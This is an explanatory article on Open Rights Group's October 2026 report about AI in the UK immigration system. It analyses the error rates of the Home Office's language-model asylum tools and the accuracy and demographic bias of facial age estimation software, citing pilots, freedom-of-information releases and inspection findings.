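# Open Rights Group's October 2026 report on AI in the UK immigration system and at the border

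## What is the report, and what does it say?

*Automated Discrimination: Unpacking the Digital Hostile Environment*, by Fabio Chiusi, is a 105-page report on artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK's immigration system and at its border. The Open Rights Group (ORG), a British digital rights organisation, published it on 27 October 2026. Chiusi's central claim is that AI in immigration has moved beyond political talk. According to Chiusi, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, is building AI into crucial parts of the system in near-total secrecy, and AI is on course to shape all the rest.

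ORG is a non-profit company funded by donations from several thousand supporters, and it campaigns on this subject. Open Rights Group's *Invite your MP to ORG's event on AI in immigration* (2026) asked supporters to get their MPs to a meeting on 13 October, with the stated aim of regulating AI and banning certain uses. ORG also runs a "Ban AI in immigration decisions" campaign, which it advertises on the report's web page. This doesn't make Chiusi's findings wrong, but his publisher had taken a side on these tools before the report came out.

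The report is easy to confuse with a shorter document that Open Rights Group (ORG) published in the same month. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing dated 12 October 2026, covers only two tools, both of which caseworkers use when deciding asylum claims. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the briefing is 20 pages long and is based on ministers' answers to MPs' written questions, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom of information requests. ORG's figures on how often the summaries fail and its demand that the Home Office suspend both tools come from the briefing. Chiusi covers the same tools among many others, and his five recommendations concern AI and migration policy in general.

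### How Chiusi worked

Chiusi used desk and literature research, interviews with experts, and Home Office documents obtained through freedom of information (FOI) requests. An FOI request is a legal demand for information held by a public body, which may refuse it on grounds set by law.

Internal documents can prove that a tool exists and show what officials meant it to do, and experts can explain how similar technology has behaved elsewhere. But to measure how often a Home Office tool goes wrong on real cases, or whether it goes wrong more often for one nationality than another, somebody has to check its output against the case files. So when Chiusi writes that the systems rely on technologies "renowned for bias", his support has to come from the general record of those technologies, or from whatever the Home Office has measured and released.

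In a passage that appears in Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, Chiusi asks how the public can judge whether surveillance towers in the Channel save lives or end them when the results aren't public. The complaint is fair, but without the records, critics can't show that the towers do harm either. Chiusi puts the burden of proof on the government. In Open Rights Group's press release of 27 October, *New report*, he argues that the public should demand evidence that AI works for migrants and for the immigration system, and only then debate whether to use it at all.

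### The Home Office and the asylum claim

The Home Office decides asylum claims and runs immigration enforcement and border control. About 101,000 people claimed asylum in the UK in 2025, slightly below the record of 105,000 in 2024, according to *Asylum in the UK*, a briefing from the University of Oxford's Migration Observatory. At the end of 2025, 49,000 applications were waiting for a first decision and 80,000 cases were waiting in the appeals system.

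Asylum is protection under the 1951 Refugee Convention for people with a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country. A claim begins when a person tells the Home Office that they want it, which they can do only inside the UK or at its border. People who cross the Channel in small boats usually do so within hours of arriving, as Walsh (2026) explains in *Q&A*, a guide to the process from the same research group. The claim then goes through these stages:

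1. **Screening.** Officials ask about identity, nationality and the route to the UK, take fingerprints and a photograph, and note in outline why the person wants asylum.
2. **Admissibility.** The Home Office may decline to examine a claim, for example because the person passed through a safe country. It seldom ends in removal to such a country: Walsh counts 38 people between January 2021 and June 2025.
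3. **The substantive interview.** A caseworker, the official who decides the claim, questions the applicant, typically for several hours and mostly by video link.
4. **The decision.** The caseworker grants or refuses protection, sometimes months after the interview. Since 2 March 2026 a person who gets refugee status may stay for 30 months, after which the Home Office reviews the case.
5. **Appeal.** Most people whom the Home Office refuses can go to an independent tribunal, where a judge hears the case afresh.

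Children who claim asylum on their own skip the screening, and a specially trained official decides their claim, according to *Short overview of the asylum procedure*. How a claim is handled therefore depends heavily on whether officials believe that the young person is under 18, which facial age estimation is meant to help them judge.

Caseworkers use the two language-model tools between the interview and the decision. One summarises the interview, and the other answers questions about the applicant's country. At this stage, the caseworker checks whether the applicant's story is detailed enough, is internally consistent, matches what they said at screening, and fits the Home Office's published notes on the country. Because caseworkers look for inconsistencies, a summary that drops or changes a detail could make a truthful applicant look unreliable.

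ORG probably overstates when it writes in its briefing that the Home Office uses both tools in every asylum decision. The government's guide, *Claim asylum in the UK*, tells applicants that they may receive protection without an interview if the other evidence is good enough. Those cases have no interview transcript to summarise.

Decisions made without these summaries could also be flawed. Walsh reports that around two in five refusals that reached a hearing in 2025 were overturned on appeal. Those hearings all took place before the summarising tool reached every caseworker. A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the caseworker made a mistake, since the judge may see new evidence. The appeal stage may change soon. A bill that went from the Commons to the Lords on 18 November 2026 would set up a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, according to the Home Office's *Immigration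 and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

### The hostile environment

Chiusi's subtitle refers to a set of policies that Theresa May, then home secretary, began in 2012 to make life in the UK difficult for people without legal immigration status. The Immigration Act 2014, for instance, required landlords and banks to check the status of tenants and customers. In the *Big Issue* magazine article *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns*, Elton (2026) recalls the government vans that carried the message "go home" to people without status.

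Chiusi argues that AI is now automating this approach. The comparison fits some of his examples better than others. Software that searches a new arrival's phone for signs of an immigration offence is close in spirit to the policies of 2012. A tool that summarises an asylum interview is less like them, because the applicant has a right to a decision and the summary can support a grant as easily as a refusal. Whether the tool harms applicants depends on how good the summaries are and how caseworkers use them.

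### The systems, and what "AI" means here

Chiusi applies the word "AI" to several quite different kinds of technology:

- **Language models** generate new text. The Home Office's two asylum tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their typical faults are to leave out something the applicant said or to add something they didn't.
- **Image recognition** matches a face to a list, or guesses an age from a photograph. It can pick out the wrong person or get the age wrong.
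- **Scoring tools** turn the recorded facts of a case into a rating, a recommendation or a coloured light. Some learn from past cases how much weight to give each fact.
- **Fixed rules** are instructions that people wrote in advance, and many computer scientists would not call them AI at all.

Cerberus, a Home Office programme that analyses data to find threats at the border, may belong in the last group. Chiusi complains that the public cannot find out whether it uses rules or machine learning.

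The difference between deep learning and fixed rules matters for Chiusi's argument about bias. He contends that deep learning, in which software picks up patterns from large amounts of data, will absorb the hostile accounts of migration in that data. A fixed rule doesn't learn from data, so it discriminates only if somebody wrote it that way, and an inspector or a judge could read the rule and identify the discrimination.

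ORG's publications also make it hard to tell which systems are live. On the report's web page, Chiusi writes that AI is "being trialled or used" for several tasks in the immigration system, without saying which are trials. In the press release, ORG lists the same tasks but doesn't mention trials, saying only that AI is "being used" for them. This leaves it unclear whether six of the ten systems below are live.

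| System | What it does | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) | Summarises asylum interview transcripts with a language model | Asylum applicants who have had an interview | In use; all caseworkers have had it since April 2026 |
| Asylum Policy Search (APS) | Answers caseworkers' questions from country policy documents with a language model | Asylum applicants awaiting a decision | In use; all caseworkers have had it since July 2025 |
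| Facial age estimation | Estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face | People seeking asylum, above all those who say they are children | Unclear from ORG's account |
| Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) | Sorts immigration cases and recommends which to act on | People with an immigration case at the Home Office | Unclear from ORG's account |
| Mobile phone searches | Sift phones for evidence of suspected immigration offences | People who entered the UK without permission | Unclear from ORG's account |
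| "Sham" marriage flags | Give a marriage a red or green light | Couples whose marriage could affect one partner's right to stay | Unclear from ORG's account |
| Live facial recognition | Compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist | Everyone who walks past the cameras | On trial, at the Port of Holyhead |
| Drones and satellites | Watch the border from above | Mainly people crossing the Channel in small boats | Unclear from ORG's account |
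| Autonomous surveillance towers | Watch the Channel | Mainly people crossing the Channel in small boats | In use, by Chiusi's account |
| Cerberus | Analyses data to find threats at the border | People crossing the border | Unclear from ORG's account |

### The argument

Chiusi calls the thinking behind these systems techno-solutionism, the habit of treating migration, a complicated human matter, as a problem that technology can fix. He accuses successive governments of it, including the present Labour one, and says it has moved enforcement from reacting to events towards predicting them. As a warning, he points to the United States, where he says the Trump administration is using AI in its mass deportations.

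This argument combines two different complaints. One is that the tools work badly, or that nobody has shown that they work. The other is that even an accurate tool would serve a policy that wrongly treats migration as a permanent emergency. Proper testing could settle the first complaint but not the second. A reader who favours strict enforcement could accept everything Chiusi writes about faulty tools and conclude that the Home Office needs better ones.

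ORG's press release summarises the report in four concerns, the first of which is bias. ORG argues that AI can reproduce the discrimination already present in a society, and that the danger grows when hostility to immigration is a reason for using it. Claudia Aradau, a professor of international politics at King's College London, goes further in a comment for the release, arguing that the systems produce hostility partly by design.

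According to Chiusi, officials routinely cite national security when they refuse FOI requests or black out documents, and in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. Calling the secrecy "near-total" still seems too strong for asylum casework. The Home Office published an evaluation of its ACS pilot in April 2025, and ministers have answered MPs' questions about the tool, though not always consistently. The phrase fits the border better, where Chiusi finds his starkest examples, the towers and Cerberus.

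ORG's third worry is dependence on foreign companies. Chiusi writes that American, Israeli and other foreign defence and security firms supply much of the technology (the press release says "most"), and that the UK may be unable to switch suppliers. He contrasts this with the government's stated wish for the country to be an "AI maker" and not an "AI taker".

The last concern is regulation. ORG says "There is no regulation," but taken literally, that contradicts a legal opinion it commissioned. The opinion concluded in March 2026 that the Home Office was probably breaking the law with its asylum tools, and cited existing rules on data protection and equality. The complaint makes more sense if it means there is no law specifically on AI, which ORG says Labour promised in its election manifesto and has not delivered.

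Bell Ribeiro-Addy, an MP from the governing Labour Party, and Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, wrote forewords. Ribeiro-Addy, who had spent months questioning ministers about the asylum tools, writes that the Home Office has been reluctant to publish documents explaining how it uses AI on asylum claims. She adds that it has not justified placing the greatest risks on people with the least power. Wishart objects that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it has used AI on their case, so they cannot challenge mistakes. He also distrusts the emphasis on speed, writing, "A quicker wrong decision is not an improvement." Neither MP calls for a ban in the passages that ORG quotes.

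## How is generative AI used in asylum decisions, and how often is it wrong?

The best evidence of how often Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) makes mistakes comes from checks by Home Office specialists between April and July 2026. They failed 45 of 203 summaries, or 22%, though a second review may bring that down to 15%. For Asylum Policy Search (APS), the other language-model tool, the Home Office has published how confident users felt, but no error rate. A faulty summary doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, and the Home Office hasn't published figures since the rollout on how often it does.

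### One claim, from interview to decision

Suppose a woman claims asylum because the police in her country detained her twice. The first time was after a protest. Two years later, they held her for three days and questioned her about her brother, who belongs to an opposition party.

She explains this to a caseworker at her substantive interview, but she may not get to say everything. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), inspects the Home Office's immigration and border work. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) reports that his inspectors found caseworkers asking applicants to keep their answers short and failing to explore important facts. Most caseworkers in his survey thought the two-hour target for an interview was too short. A summary of the woman's interview cannot include her brother if she never gets to mention him.

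The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). ACS generates a short summary of it for the caseworker who will decide the claim. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often decided the claims of people they had interviewed. For them the summary is a reminder, but a caseworker who wasn't at the interview has no memory to check it against.

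The caseworker also needs to know how the woman's country treats people like her. APS lets caseworkers ask questions about the Home Office's country notes in a chat window, such as whether the police detain relatives of opposition members. It finds the relevant notes and earlier responses to requests for country information, then generates a summary. Caseworkers in the pilot used it both before interviews and when writing decisions. The Home Office says caseworkers still need to open the full document.

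Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) explains the two-stage test that caseworkers use to decide a claim. The caseworker first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the woman has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that would make her fear persecution, and whether she does fear it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would be persecuted if she went back. Her brother could matter at both stages, since the police may see her as an opponent because of him. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, but a summary that leaves out her brother makes her case look weaker.

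All caseworkers got APS in July 2025. In *Asylum*, a written answer dated 28 April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told MPs that ACS had gone live the day before and that the arrangements for evaluating it and collecting feedback were still "being set out" (Norris, 2026).

Sources disagree about which model the tools use. Open Rights Group names GPT-4o in its October briefing, but its January 2026 policy paper, *Automating the hostile environment*, refers to ChatGPT-4. The magazine WIRED named GPT-4, a model from 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The newsletter author Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document settles the question. The difference could affect the error figures. OpenAI released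 GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the ACS pilot began, so the pilot may have tested a different model from the one caseworkers use now.

### How a summary goes wrong

A language model generates a summary one word or part of a word at a time, based on the transcript, the instructions and the text generated so far. It doesn't have to copy sentences from the transcript, and nothing in this process guarantees that a fluent sentence is true.

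In the woman's case, the summary might mention the protest and the first detention but leave out the second. It might say that the police "spoke to her about a relative", which is close to what she said but leaves out why it matters. Or it might include a date for the protest that she never gave. If that date conflicts with what she said at screening, she could look dishonest.

Open Rights Group's legal opinion lists several reasons for such errors. Researchers have found that language models can neglect the middle of a long text, so they could miss the second detention if it comes up on page 27 of 50. How well a model picks out what is relevant depends partly on its instructions, which the Home Office won't publish. Models also struggle with ambiguous words and with what a speaker only implies, and they tend to be less accurate about cultures that seldom appear in English-language text.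 Those studies tested other material, such as short stories, so they show what could go wrong with ACS but not how often it does.

Omissions are the hardest errors for caseworkers to catch. A caseworker can catch an invented date by searching the transcript for it, but if the summary leaves out a detention, they will only notice if they remember the interview or read the whole transcript closely. Looking for gaps doesn't help, because any summary of 50 pages has to leave out most of the content.

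The pilot version of ACS made checking even harder because its summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit this. APS appears to provide references, although the lawyers assumed it didn't. In the APS pilot, users said they got enough information and references for 82% of queries.

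### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two of the units where caseworkers decide claims. It compared caseworkers who had the tool with others in the same units who didn't, and asked both groups to log information on each case.

| | ACS pilot | APS pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
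| Caseworkers without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Users interviewed | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office acknowledged that it chose units that were available rather than representative of the whole system, and that it relied on caseworkers' reports about their own work. The two savings add up to an hour per case, but the pilots used different units, so the Home Office didn't test what happens when one caseworker has both tools.

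In the ACS pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office didn't publish the total number of summaries. If it was close to the 334 cases logged, the specialists removed about 30.

The Home Office sampled decisions from both groups, found that a similar share met its standards, and concluded that ACS had made decisions neither better nor worse. But the caseworkers had worked only from summaries that passed the screening, so the result shows little about what happens when nobody removes the bad ones, which is how ACS now seems to work. In April 2026, an MP asked Norris how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He replied with the same text he had used for a question about monitoring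 in general, which mentions no check before a summary reaches the caseworker.

The pilot also can't rule out bias. Outcomes for the most common nationality didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but the numbers were too small to test every nationality and characteristic. The Home Office has withheld further information about its evaluation, and the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

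Critics often cite the pilot's finding that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries. The survey had only 26 responses, so that figure represents six people, and the favourable results are just as uncertain. Twenty people (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 17 (65%) wanted to keep using the tool. Only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. For APS, 79% of 39 respondents were confident that its answers accurately reflected the country notes, and two people (5%) were not.

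The Home Office recommended fixing the limitations before any full rollout, monitoring the tools closely at first, and then evaluating them again on a larger scale. When an MP asked about error rates a week before ACS went live, the Home Office still relied on the pilot in its reply (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*).

### The checks since April 2026

The newer figures come from Home Office responses to FOI requests, which Illingworth reports. Specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout, and 139 passed while 45 failed. Summaries that failed or that someone flagged went to a second review, where 30 of the 56 failed.

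These numbers don't quite add up. Passes and failures come to 184, which leaves 19 summaries without a reported result. Perhaps specialists flagged them for the second review without passing or failing them. But then 64 summaries should have gone to that review (45 plus 19), and only 56 have a reported result. The failure rate depends on how one treats the gap:

| How to count | Calculation | Failure rate |
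|---|---|---|
| First-stage failures among all summaries checked | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| Leaving out the 19 without a reported result | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| Counting all 19 as failures | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Counting only failures at the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% |

Electronic Immigration Network quotes ORG as giving figures of 22% and 15% and calling both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. ORG found the procedure unclear, but if the second review was meant to correct the first, 15% is the better estimate, because 26 of the 56 summaries didn't fail when specialists looked at them again.

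The sample is also small. If the Home Office picked the 203 summaries at random, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true first-stage failure rate was probably between 16% and 28%. The same calculation for the 15% figure gives a range of 10% to 20%. How the Home Office chose the summaries matters more than either margin. The figures are too high for ACS as a whole if specialists mostly looked at summaries that had already caused concern, and too low if they mostly saw simple cases.

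#### Relevance doesn't count

The specialists mark summaries on a form with five criteria, only two of which can make a summary fail. A summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for consistency, which means factual accuracy. Illingworth explains that another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A summary can score poorly for relevance and still pass.

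A specialist might well fail a summary of the woman's interview that never mentioned detention, since it would be useless for getting to know the case. But a summary that accurately described the protest and the first detention could pass as consistent and useful for orientation, even if it left out the second detention, which her claim depends on. The failure rate therefore probably misses some of the errors that caseworkers are least likely to notice.

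#### Has ACS got worse since the pilot?

Failures appear to have risen from 9% to 22%, and the gap looks too large to be due to chance if both samples were representative. Using the 15% figure, it's much less clear whether failures have risen.

The two rates don't measure the same thing, though. Missing information was enough to remove a summary in the pilot but isn't always enough to fail one now, which should make the newer rate lower. But specialists can now fail an accurate summary because it isn't useful, which the Home Office doesn't list among its reasons for removing summaries in the pilot. The pilot also took place in two units, while the newer checks follow a rollout to all caseworkers, and the model may have changed. The comparison isn't good evidence that ACS has deteriorated, but it is better evidence that the pilot's 9% was too low an estimate for live use. Even 9% is high for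 a document that caseworkers may rely on when deciding whether someone needs protection.

#### What share of summaries did anyone check?

Open Rights Group writes that specialists checked "just 0.3% of total generated summaries" between April and July, but Illingworth points out that the Home Office hasn't released the total. The 0.3% is based on an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months. The 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that.

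This probably overestimates the number of summaries. ACS went live at the end of April, so it ran for about three months of the period, not four. A case the Home Office handles in a given month also doesn't necessarily produce a new interview and summary. About 8,400 people a month claimed asylum in 2025. If ACS summarised one interview per person at that rate, it would have generated about 25,000 summaries in three months, and the specialists would have checked 0.8% of them. The real total could be higher or lower, because caseworkers also interview people who claimed earlier and some applicants never have an interview.

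Either way, the checks protect very few applicants, because specialists would have checked fewer than 1% of summaries. For the rest, the caseworker is the only person likely to spot a problem. The low coverage doesn't make the 22% figure unreliable, because a random sample of 203 is about as precise for 70,000 summaries as it is for 25,000.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a feedback inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. If 15% of 25,000 summaries would have failed a specialist's check, 3,750 were bad. These figures are rough, but unless the sample was very unrepresentative, caseworkers must be missing most of the errors, or noticing them and not reporting them.

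#### APS

Much less is known about APS, although caseworkers have had it for longer. Norris told MPs in April that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

The inspectorate provides the best outside evidence. Tuckett found the effectiveness and reliability of APS "varied". In his July 2025 survey, 95 of 252 caseworkers said they had used it, and only six had used ACS, which was not yet generally available. Among the 138 who gave a view on the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, 15% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question didn't separate APS from other tools, and inspectors found evidence of inappropriate use of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with those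 cases.

### Can caseworkers read everything and still save 23 minutes?

Ministers respond to concerns about errors by saying that the summary is only an aid. Norris told MPs that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. If they do, a bad summary should do limited harm, because they will find the detention it left out when they read the transcript.

That reply is hard to reconcile with the benefit that ministers claim. In a March 2026 answer, Norris cited the pilot's finding that caseworkers with ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. If 23 minutes is 32%, caseworkers took about 72 minutes without the tool and about 49 with it. They saved this time on reviewing the transcript, which is supposed to protect applicants from a bad summary. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the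 transcript.

This goes a little too far. People can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory and introduced them to the basis of the claim. A caseworker who did the interview might also need less time to find the important passages. And since caseworkers logged their own times, part of the saving may not be real. Still, some of the 23 minutes probably came from skimming or skipping parts of the transcript. The Home Office could test this by giving caseworkers summaries with known omissions and seeing how many they catch. The pilot instead relied on interviews with 11 users, none of whom thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

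Caseworkers also have strong reasons to save time. In Tuckett's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, while 2% said quality. The Home Office had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. A caseworker under this pressure who has a clear summary may not read all 50 pages closely, even if the rules require it.

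The Home Office checks whether caseworkers have considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. But its internal target was to sample 2% of decisions, and a reviewer of a finished decision can't easily tell how closely someone read the transcript. Turley confirmed that the check doesn't cover the summary itself. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing, adds that caseworkers don't have to verify what the tools generate against the original documents. That doesn't contradict the ministers, since a caseworker can read the transcript without comparing it with the summary.

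Decisions were often poor before caseworkers used ACS. In the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory (the Home Office's own figure was 62%), and reviewers judged 6% to be probably wrong or to have failed on a matter such as safeguarding. A fair test would therefore compare decisions made with and without the summaries, and include the bad summaries that the pilot removed. ACS might even help some caseworkers, for instance by reminding them of something they had forgotten since the interview.

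It isn't clear that the tools have sped up the system either. Electronic Immigration Network reports ORG's finding that the average number of initial decisions a month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures don't show that ACS slowed decisions, because the backlog had shrunk and much else had changed. But a saving of 23 minutes is small compared with a wait that can last months, and faster reading won't shorten that wait much if other steps cause the delays. In Tuckett's survey, conducted before the ACS rollout, 40% of those with a view said that AI tools had made them more productive and 28% disagreed.

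### What applicants are told, and what they can correct

The woman in the example is the person most likely to notice that the summary omits her second detention, but the Home Office won't show it to her before deciding her claim or tell her that it exists. Illingworth reports that Turley confirmed in August that applicants are "not specifically told" about the use of AI on their claims, and that the Home Office didn't tell people during the ACS pilot either.

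She can get the transcript and recording of her interview and ask the Home Office to correct the record. But Open Rights Group says applicants can neither see nor correct the summary. According to the legal opinion, this may breach data protection law. Correcting the transcript doesn't solve the problem, because the summary can leave out the second detention even when the transcript is accurate.

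If the Home Office refuses her claim, its written decision might cite an invented date as a reason to disbelieve her, and her lawyer could then point to the transcript. An omission would be harder to trace. The decision might say that the police have shown little interest in her, without mentioning the three days when they asked about her brother. She could raise the second detention on appeal, but she wouldn't know whether the caseworker had read about it and given it little weight, or had never seen it.

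## How is AI used on the faces and phones of people who arrive?

Well before the asylum interview, immigration officers may have to decide whether a young person without papers is a child. The Home Office wants to help them with facial age estimation software, but it isn't using the software for real decisions yet. According to its published timetable, it is testing the software throughout 2026 and will introduce it at the border in 2027. Officers may also search the phones of people who arrive, and Parliament gave them new powers to do so in 2025. ORG claims that AI sifts what they find, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

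### Why 18 matters, and how officers judge it now

Local authorities look after children who arrive alone, while adults go into adult accommodation. If officers mistake a child for an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and the Home Office can detain and remove the child, according to *Asylum by Algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The opposite mistake puts an adult among children in care or at school.

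Officers make an initial age decision only when they doubt the age a person gives. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide dated 29 May, explains that some adults claim to be children to avoid removal, some children claim to be adults to stay with friends, and some people don't know how old they are. If the person has no valid documents, officers go by appearance and demeanour. They may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that both very strongly suggest the person is "significantly over 18". If the person doesn't meet that test but doubt remains, officers treat them as a child and pass the case to a local authority. Social workers often then carry out a longer assessment, known as "Merton-compliant" after the court case that set its standard.

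POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports 6,400 age dispute cases in the year to March 2026. Officers initially assessed 43% of these people, or about 2,750, as adults. Later assessments found that 17% of those classed as adults between July and December 2025 were children. If that share held all year, officers classed about 470 children as adults. Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics* notes that hundreds of cases were still pending when the Home Office released the figures, so the true number could be higher.

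The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity, counts 755 such children in 2025, according to *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* in the trade publication Biometric Update. The two counts cover different periods and may define cases differently. The article also gets the 17% figure backwards, describing it as people wrongly identified as children.

David Bolt, Tuckett's predecessor as chief inspector, inspected these decisions between July 2024 and February 2025. In *Inspection report published*, Bolt (2025) wrote that many long-standing concerns remained unanswered, and that some had increased for people arriving by small boat. His inspectors saw some sensitive interviews and well-reasoned decisions, but also adversarial questioning and decisions that relied on generic physical features, according to extracts in Electronic Immigration Network's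 *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*.

The inspectors looked at 38 people whom the Home Office had classed as adults and local authorities then assessed. The local authorities found that 22 of them (58%) were under 18. This is much higher than 17% because it covers only people who got a second assessment, whom officers are more likely to have been wrong about. The 17% covers everyone initially classed as an adult, and it may be too low because any children who never got a second assessment are still counted as adults.

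Bolt was especially critical of how little the Home Office learned from its mistakes. He found "a surprising lack of curiosity" about decisions that others later overturned, and said staff generally thought the later assessments were too different to learn from. He called it "obtuse and vexing" to deny that some initial decisions are wrong. He also asked critics to accept that some migrants lie about their age, and that having no check would encourage more to do so. The Home Office (2025) accepted all eight of his recommendations, and promised to evaluate officers' training by December 2025 and make progress on minimum quality standards by March 2026.

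### How software turns a face into an age

Developers train age-estimation software on a very large number of photographs of people whose ages they know. The software converts each face into a set of numbers and learns which patterns in those numbers match which ages. When an officer gives it a new photograph, it converts that face the same way and estimates an age, such as 19, or a range. Unlike the live facial recognition on trial at Holyhead, it doesn't identify anyone or search a database.

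The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated age and the real one. According to the Home Office guide, even the best systems have an average error of around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. Many errors are larger than that, so someone estimated to be 19 could easily be 16 or 22. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two in five estimates are off by more than 2.5 years and one in 20 by more than six.

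Mean absolute error also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. If the software estimates that one 17-year-old is 15 and another is 19, the mean error is two years. It is also two years if the software estimates that both are 19, but this is worse for children because both are wrongly classed as adults.

### The plan since July 2025

Angela Eagle, then the minister responsible for asylum, announced the plan on 22 July 2025, the day she published Bolt's report. In her statement, UK Parliament's *Age assessment checks* (2025), she called facial age estimation probably the most cost-effective option. She said it could be much quicker than X-rays or MRI scans, at a fraction of the cost, and needed no medical procedure. She hoped to integrate it fully during 2026, subject to further testing, but the target is now 2027.

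A scientific committee had advised the Home Office on such methods since 2021. Lighthouse Reports found that the Home Office disbanded it days before the announcement, and two members said that nobody had consulted them about the plan. One of them, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspected that this was because "we would have been quite damning about it". Eagle told Parliament that the Home Office would keep consulting experts.

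*AI facial recognition to check age of asylum seekers* (McKeon, 2026) reported that the Home Office announced a £322,000 contract for facial age estimation on 29 May 2026 with Akhter Computers, an IT company based in Harlow. Cognitec, a German facial recognition company, supplies the algorithm as a subcontractor. The contract runs for three years from 1 June, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. At 6,400 cases a year, the system would cost about £17 a case, not counting staff time, which helps explain its appeal.

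The Home Office guide describes facial age estimation as under test and not in use, which settles a point that ORG's publications leave unclear. Biometric Update wrote that the award moved the technology into "operational use", but the guide, from the same day, contradicts this. The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the test and trial reports independently.

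### How accurate is it?

The main independent tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' algorithms on about 11 million official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that no algorithm was best in all cases. Accuracy depended strongly on image quality and on the person's sex, age and region of birth.

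For people aged 18 to 24, an earlier Cognitec algorithm's age estimates were off by an average of 2.5 years on photographs from immigration offices and 3.1 years on photographs from border crossings. On the border photographs, the average error was 2.4 years for an Innovatrics algorithm and 5.1 years for two Dermalog algorithms. Officers take the border photographs with a webcam, often in poor light or with the person's head at an angle. Those photographs are probably closer to what the Home Office will get from people who have just landed.

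Cognitec submitted a newer algorithm in April 2026. NIST (2026) published the results as charts, and Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind them. The algorithm estimated more than two-thirds of the 16-year-olds in the border photographs to be adults, and more than a third of those in the better-quality photographs from immigration offices.

It also estimated that more than half of the 16-year-olds born in West Africa were over 18, compared with less than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. The difference between the sexes was less consistent, as boys were more likely than girls to be classed as adults in the border photographs but less likely in those from immigration offices.

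These comparisons use region of birth, which is only a rough guide to skin tone, so they can't show whether the algorithm's errors come from darker skin itself, from how cameras capture it, or from something else that varies by region. The regions are also broad. NIST's West African group includes Nigeria, Ghana and Mali, while Sudan, Ethiopia and Somalia are in a separate East African group, so the West African figure may not apply to every African teenager who arrives at Dover.

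The Home Office's own test found a similar problem. The Home Office refused Lighthouse Reports' FOI request for the test report, saying officials needed a "safe space" for debate, but Lighthouse Reports then obtained a leaked copy. The report, dated April 2025, covers seven algorithms and 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. It focuses on the best-performing supplier, which may or may not be Cognitec.

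That supplier's algorithm estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18 and was less accurate on female faces. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, enough to class a 14-year-old as an adult if the algorithm overestimates her age. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group in age disputes in 2025.

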